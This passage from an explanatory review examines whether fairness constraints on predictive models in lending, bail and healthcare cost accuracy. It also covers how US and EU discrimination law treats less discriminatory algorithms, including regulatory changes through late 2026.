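The most sweeping rejection of the trade-off is Cofone's conference draft, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025). Cofone finds the idea in Google's 2020 recommendations on AI regulation and in a 2023 call from DARPA, the American military's research agency. He argues that models predict measurable stand-ins for what decision-makers care about. For example, an employer wants good employees, but the model may predict how closely candidates resemble people the firm has hired before. If a fairness constraint makes those predictions less accurate, the firm may still hire equally good or better people.

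Cofone accepts that a trade-off can be real, but only if three conditions hold:

- The definition of fairness does not itself include accuracy.
- The stand-in closely tracks what the decision-maker wants to predict.
- The stand-in is not biased.

Skin-cancer detection could satisfy all three. A biopsy gives a reliable diagnosis, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin. A model that had to flag equal shares of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned patients would either lead to unnecessary biopsies or miss cancers.

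The first condition is mistaken because equal accuracy doesn't require high accuracy. A model can have equal error rates for two groups because it performs badly for both. Cofone argues that equalized odds and equal opportunity cannot conflict with accuracy because they compare how well a model performs in each group. But both constraints lowered accuracy for the lender with evenly spread scores, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equal false positive rates would increase violent crime in Broward County.

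The trade-off also remains when labels are noisy, unless the labels carry almost no information. Suppose a lender's records reverse 10% of outcomes at random in both groups. A borrower whose probability of repaying is 0.6 according to the records has a true probability of 0.625. Refusing this borrower instead of approving them adds 0.2 expected errors on the recorded labels but 0.25 on the true ones, so the recorded labels understate the loss in accuracy.

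The third condition is closer to correct, because when labels are biased, a recorded loss can actually be a gain. In the running example, though, this happened only when the records mislabelled more than 9.6% of group B's repayers.

Cofone calls the skin-cancer case uncommon, but the draft also gives an example from lending, a very common setting. If reliable financial indicators strongly predict repayment, requiring equal approval rates can lead to more defaults. Cofone is right that there is no general trade-off, but the conditions do not identify the cases where one exists. In their published article on criminal justice, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim more cautiously that fairness constraints do not necessarily make predictions of reoffending less accurate.

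### A theorem about any constraint

Once the population, labels, features and measures are fixed, no constraint can raise the best achievable accuracy. This is a theorem, and it holds however people describe the problem.

Posing the problem as an optimisation does not presuppose a conflict either. Unlike the cars and planes in the steel example, which compete for the same steel, accuracy and fairness do not draw on a shared supply, so their frontier can shrink to a single point where both are as high as possible. Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura show in *Algorithm Design* that the shape of their frontier depends on a property of the inputs that they call group skew. Researchers can therefore use the framework to measure how much conflict there is. Rodolfa and colleagues measured the trade-off in public services and found it negligible, while Wick and colleagues found that it could reverse when they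 tested on true labels.

But the theorem has little to do with fairness, because it holds for any constraint, however arbitrary. Calling the trade-off "inherent" may give the false impression that fairness and accuracy conflict by nature. How much accuracy is lost depends on the choice of labels, features and measures.

The criticism of the word "cost" also has some merit. Suppose the lender with evenly spread scores starts from demographic parity and considers switching to the most accurate rule. The lender would make 35 fewer errors per 10,000 borrowers, but would also take loans from 347 people in group B, 164 of whom would have repaid, and give loans to 278 people in group A. The lender could describe the difference as 35 errors caused by fairness or as 347 loans lost to accuracy. Both descriptions are correct, but each treats a different rule as the default. Cooper and Abrams do not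 test whether the wording affects what readers or policymakers decide, so its practical effect is uncertain.

As Cooper and Abrams acknowledge, Corbett-Davies and colleagues are a partial exception. They follow their section on the cost of fairness with one called "The cost of public safety", which reports the racial disparities that result from pursuing safety alone. They also suggest changes that their frontier leaves out. A court could collect better data, raise the cut-off so that it detains fewer people of every race, or replace jail with supervision in the community so that mistakes do less harm. Researchers who describe a trade-off can still look beyond it, but they have to remember that the frontier contains only the options they put into the model.

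Avoiding trade-off language has risks too. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) find that most guidance on AI fairness from American and European regulators does not explain which kind of fairness should prevail when two conflict, yet leaves little room for any shortcoming. A developer who follows such guidance still has to choose between the two, and the public may never learn how the developer chose.

Naming the quantities involved would be more informative. The lender could report that demographic parity reduces correct predictions of recorded repayment by 35 per 10,000 borrowers. A reader could then ask whether the records are right, whether all errors matter equally, and who gains or loses a loan.

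### Stating the assumptions and changing them

Cooper and Abrams propose that researchers state their normative assumptions, with help from social scientists if necessary, and then change them to see whether the conclusions still hold. The bail study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows what this would involve. They already state most of the assumptions below:

| Assumption | In the study | A possible change | Effect of the change |
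|---|---|---|---|
| Every detention does equal harm | Stated | Detaining a child's sole carer does more harm | The best unconstrained rule has a higher cut-off for carers |
| A violent re-arrest stands for a violent crime | Stated, with a discussion of biased policing | Police miss more of one group's violent crime | The estimated loss could rise, fall or become a gain |
| Among people with similar prior convictions, detention rates should be equal | One of three fairness measures tested | Any feature that predicts crime justifies a difference | The estimated increase in crime falls from 4% to zero |
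| Only immediate effects count | Stated | Each detention causes some later crime | The cut-off rises for everyone |
| The court must detain or release | Stated, with alternatives suggested | Supervision halves violent crime by everyone released | Demographic parity adds half as many crimes, but the increase is still 9% |
| The state may detain people for crimes they might commit | Not defended | It may not | No detention rule is acceptable, however accurate or equal |

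The first row shows why changing an assumption can be more useful than stating it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention sole carers, but do not work out how the best rule would change for them. Suppose a court detains sole carers only if their risk is at least 45%, and other defendants if their risk is at least 30%. It would then release a sole carer with a 40% risk and detain another defendant with the same risk. If sole carers were more common in one group, the groups would have different detention rates even at the same level of risk, without any fairness constraint. The proof still holds if the court ranks people by the net benefit of detention. But the best unconstrained rule would no longer apply one risk cut-off to everyone, which is the kind of equality that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite in support of the rule.

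The best rules with and without a constraint would still differ under most of these changes. The study's 9% estimate is less secure because it depends on how well re-arrests measure crime.

Cooper takes the idea of changing assumptions from the economist Edward Leamer, who wrote that an inference is not believable if minor changes in assumptions can reverse it. Leamer's test is harder to apply to values, because it is often unclear which changes are minor. Treating a wrongful refusal as 1% worse than a bad loan is a small change from treating them as equal, but no scale measures the change from requiring equal detention rates to requiring equal false positive rates.

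A conclusion that depends on a value can still be strong. Someone who believes the state may not jail harmless people to prevent crime has a good reason to support a policy whose justification depends on that belief. Identifying the values behind a conclusion is most useful for showing readers what they would have to accept. It does not establish whether they should accept those values, and Cooper and Abrams themselves do not consider it sufficient.

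Some recent work on fairness does make value judgements explicit. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) minimize a weighted sum of errors while keeping the difference in false negative rates within a small tolerance. They consider it an advantage that their method "surfaces the ethical choice of error costs". *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* offers a framework for morally justifying a fairness measure. The framework considers both the causes of an inequality and what the people concerned can claim from the decision-maker. These examples show that value judgements can be made explicit, but not how often this happens.

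Researchers could also state their values as a formality. Narayanan says that companies selling hiring software use bias audits as a selling point, but that, to his knowledge, none has ever allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance.

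## When does a claimed loss of accuracy justify a disparity in law?

A lender that rejects a larger share of applicants from one group than from another may be able to defend its model in court by arguing that a fairer model would predict repayment less accurately. The strength of that defence depends on how close the model is to the fairness-accuracy frontier and how much accuracy the court expects the lender to give up.

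American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, describe a typical disparate-impact case in three steps:

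1. The plaintiff shows that the rule harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The organisation shows that it needs the rule for a legitimate purpose, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

The trade-off matters most at the third step, but Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) report in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that courts rarely reach this step in lending cases and regulators usually settle before it. Judges have therefore said little about what counts as a less discriminatory alternative.

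European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This proportionality requirement can lead to a different result from the American test. For the lender with evenly spread scores, the most accurate rule avoids 35 errors per 10,000 borrowers but leaves a gap of 12.5 percentage points in acceptance rates. An American court that required an alternative to be equally accurate would find none, because every rule with a smaller gap makes more errors. A European court could decide that avoiding 35 errors is too small a benefit to justify the gap.

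### How much accuracy can an alternative lose?

American courts and regulators differ on how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some require it to be "equally effective" and others only "approximately equally effective". The federal housing department has also changed its position, according to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). In 2020 it said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more.

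Lenders have had to set their own limits on how much performance to give up for a fairer model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of lenders and other people who work on fair lending, found that some firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best. Upturn, a non-profit group that helped write the study, reports that search methods vary widely between firms.

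*Algorithmic UDAP* lists two other standards in use. Some institutions consider any model that outperforms an earlier version of their own system. Others consider models whose performance falls within the statistical margin of error of the current one. Under this second standard, a lender with more test data would have fewer alternatives to consider. If the lender in the example tested its model on 1,000 borrowers, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points, so the rule for demographic parity, which loses 0.35 points, would qualify. With 100,000 borrowers, the margin would be 0.27 points and the rule would not qualify.

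### Equally accurate models

A lender may be able to satisfy equal opportunity without losing any accuracy. Suppose two models wrongly accept equal numbers of defaulters, and each wrongly refuses 25 of the 100 repayers in the first lending example. One refuses 5 of the 60 repayers in group A and 20 of the 40 in group B. The other refuses 15 and 10, which is a quarter of the repayers in each group. The models are equally accurate, but only the second satisfies equal opportunity. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where many models have similar accuracy but make different predictions.

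*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can hardly call its model necessary if an equally accurate model with less disparate impact is available. The paper proposes that companies should have to show that they searched reasonably for such a model before using their own, and that new regulations should require this search. This would move much of the work from plaintiffs, who seldom have the data, to the companies that train the models.

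Multiplicity helps only if the lender's model falls short of the frontier. The lender in the example already has the most accurate rule, at 73.1%, so it can't reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. But if its model were only 72% accurate, it could switch to a rule that satisfies demographic parity and is 72.8% accurate. Real lenders don't know the true scores, so most could probably improve their models somewhat.

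Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple way to reduce a disparity. They retrained the same kind of model many times on random resamples of the training data, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on held-out data, and evaluated that model on further data. With random forests on the Adult data, choosing from 100 models reduced the gap by about one percentage point compared with the average candidate, and performance improved slightly. With logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but performance fell too. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, they found no significant reduction.

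The chosen random forest was the fairest of the candidates on new data in only 37% of trials. In the other trials, a firm searching in good faith would have rejected a model that later proved fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for considering and rejecting such models.

A firm could keep retraining for ever, so Hays and colleagues work out when it can reasonably stop. The firm divides the cost of training one more model by the value it places on a one-point reduction in disparity. If these are $2,500 and $50,000, it should continue until the expected reduction from the next model drops below 0.05 points. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on that expected reduction that holds with high probability, and the firm could show this limit to a court. On public credit and housing datasets, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after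 about 60 models.

The result covers only repetitions of the same training procedure, so a different set of features might still produce a much fairer model. The stopping point also depends on the $50,000, which is a normative assumption. A firm that placed little value on reducing disparity could stop almost at once, so a court would have to examine that figure as well as the algorithm.

### Finding an alternative, or ruling one out

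Gillis and colleagues search more systematically, across all linear models, which accept applicants whose weighted sum of features reaches a cut-off. Their method minimises disparity while keeping the false negative and false positive rates no higher than the existing model's. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, which would allow a model that made fewer wrongful refusals but more bad loans, and so could lose the lender money. The method counts actual decisions instead of using a smooth approximation, so it can sometimes prove that no linear model does better.

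One audit used data from FICO, the credit-scoring company, on 10,459 credit applicants to compare people with short credit records, or "thin files", with everyone else. A thin file is not a protected characteristic, but lenders use it as a proxy for one in internal audits.

| Measured on the audit data | Existing model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negative rates | 13.9 points | 3.3 points |
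| False negative rate | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| False positive rate | 9.6% | 8.6% |

The alternative was better on all three measures. Gillis and colleagues ran 18 such audits on three datasets, and the lower disparity persisted on separate test data in 15 of them. They reject alternatives that assign applicants to models at random, as the reductions method does, because a refused applicant could reapply until they were assigned a favourable model.

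Some of their results also show how a search can mislead. On German Credit, the alternative to one model reduced the false negative rate on the audit data from 36% to zero. The audit data covered only about 200 people, with 56 features each, so a model could fit that data almost perfectly without predicting well for anyone else.

Laufer and colleagues show that a less discriminatory algorithm can't be defined by measured accuracy and disparity alone. A plaintiff could propose a rule that accepts exactly the people in the lender's original data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but be useless for future applicants. Developers normally detect such rules with held-out data, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory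 algorithm as one that a court can reasonably *project* to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory. Courts would have to consider, for example, whether a proposed model is much more complex than the lender's.

A lender might also object that finding the fairest model is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that checking whether any fairer rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But they prove that a firm with full knowledge of the population can efficiently get as close to the fairest rule as it likes. The objection is therefore weak if courts ignore very small improvements.

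Different base rates are also a weak defence. Laufer and colleagues show that such differences rule out an equally accurate model with no disparity only if the existing model is very accurate. The lender's model is 73% accurate, far below the limit of 95% that perfect prediction could reach under demographic parity. However, that limit assumes that somebody could choose a rule after seeing who repaid, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not achieve what the formula allows.

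Wilms and Heitz offer a tighter limit. Their frontier covers every possible rule based on the same features, and a regulator can draw it using only the distribution of scores in each group. If the lender with evenly spread scores claimed that demographic parity would lower its accuracy by three points, the regulator could use the frontier to show that the necessary loss is only 0.35 points.

The frontier is better at ruling out alternatives than at establishing them. If the lender's model lies on it, no alternative based on the same features can improve accuracy or reduce the disparity without worsening the other. If the model lies below it, a better rule exists, but that rule may need a separate cut-off for each group. The calculation also depends on good estimates of the scores. A weak prediction model pushes the estimated scores towards the average, which can make the frontier look lower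 than it is and a poor model look like the best available.

### A test for joint improvement

Auerbach and colleagues designed a statistical test for the third step of a disparate-impact case. It checks whether an existing algorithm can be made more accurate for both groups and fairer at the same time:

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to build a candidate algorithm, by any method.
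3. Use the second part to test whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and take the median p-value. For a test at the 5% level, conclude that an improvement exists only if the median is below 2.5%.

The repetition makes the test harder to manipulate. Someone who ran ten independent tests at the 5% level and reported only the best would find a false improvement 40% of the time. A favourable median is much harder to get, because at least half the divisions must give a favourable result.

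The researchers applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The data covered 48,784 patients, and the hospital automatically enrolled those with the highest 3% of risk scores. They measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year, and unfairness by the difference in that number between Black and White patients. In the first of seven divisions of the data, enrolled Black patients had an average of 6.3 illnesses and enrolled White patients 5.1. The candidate algorithm selected sicker patients in both groups, averaging about 7.4 illnesses in each. The median p-value was 0.0001, and further tests supported the claim that the disparity could be reduced by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

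This is strong evidence against the hospital's algorithm, provided that its purpose is to find the sickest patients. When the researchers instead measured accuracy by future healthcare costs, which the original algorithm predicted, they could not establish a joint improvement. The hospital's defence would therefore depend on whether a court accepted predicting costs as a legitimate purpose, which no statistical test can decide.

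A negative result is also hard to interpret, because there may be no better algorithm, too little data to find one, or a poor method for building candidates. A lender therefore could not use a negative result to prove that its disparity was unavoidable.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

The way to reduce a disparity that loses the least accuracy may be illegal. The most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity sets a lower cut-off for group B than for group A, which risks being disparate treatment if race or sex defines the groups. A lender that used this rule to avoid a disparate impact claim could then face a disparate treatment claim.

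Suppose a court considers alternatives that lose up to one or two points of accuracy. The smallest gap in acceptance rates the lender can reach depends heavily on which rules are lawful. The second and third rows below assume that it knows only each applicant's score:

| Rules the lender may use | Smallest gap, losing up to 1 point | Smallest gap, losing up to 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cut-off for each group | 0 | 0 |
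| Any rule based on the score alone | 8.9 points | 5.9 points |
| A single cut-off for everyone | 10.1 points | 9.2 points |

To reach 5.9 points without group labels, the lender would accept applicants who score 0.46 or higher, except those between 0.80 and 0.86, who all belong to group A. The rule works only because the lender can infer group membership from a high score, even though membership is not an input.

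Trained models can do something similar. Wilms and Heitz found that an algorithm reproduced group-specific cut-offs without access to the sensitive attribute. They ask whether such a model is discriminatory if explicit group cut-offs are, but leave the question open. Either answer causes difficulties. If only the inputs matter, the law would favour a rule that rejects some of the lender's best applicants over separate cut-offs that achieve more at a lower cost. If the developer's purpose matters, any search for a less discriminatory model could be suspect, because the developer chooses among models by their effects on different groups.

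In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black ones. A lender that compares models before using any of them is in a stronger position than the city, because it isn't taking away a result that an applicant has already earned. Retraining is also legally safer than separate cut-offs, even when it achieves less, because the retrained models do not use the protected characteristic directly.

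### The law in December 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing the law, in line with other agencies.

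The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, has also changed its rules. In November 2025 it proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, describes a lawsuit filed on 29 October 2026 over the bureau's removal or narrowing of three protections in that regulation. The center represents the plaintiffs, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second suit against the change.

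Agencies have also withdrawn support for some lending that openly takes group membership into account. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders design loans for communities that have lacked access to credit. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reported that seven agencies had rescinded 2022 guidance encouraging these programmes.

None of this repeals the underlying statutes, and private plaintiffs can still bring some cases:

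- **Employment.** As Liu and colleagues note in their work on missing outcomes, Congress wrote the less discriminatory alternative into employment law in 1991. Workers can sue under it.
- **Mortgages.** The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, allows disparate-impact claims.
- **Other loans.** Gillis and colleagues report that lower courts have accepted such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. The bureau's new rules make these claims harder to bring.
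- **Federally funded services.** Enforcement depends on the agencies that provide the money. The hospital in Auerbach and colleagues' study could therefore have a weak defence and still face no case if the health department chose not to act.

Some states have gone in the opposite direction. In January 2025, New Jersey's attorney general issued guidance that Laufer and colleagues cite as an example of officials telling firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

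The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It requires high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals and many hiring tools, to have technical documentation, automatic logging and an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or set a maximum disparity, so a lender could meet these duties and still have to justify a gap in acceptance rates under discrimination law.

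When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The ban on indirect discrimination does not depend on that timetable.
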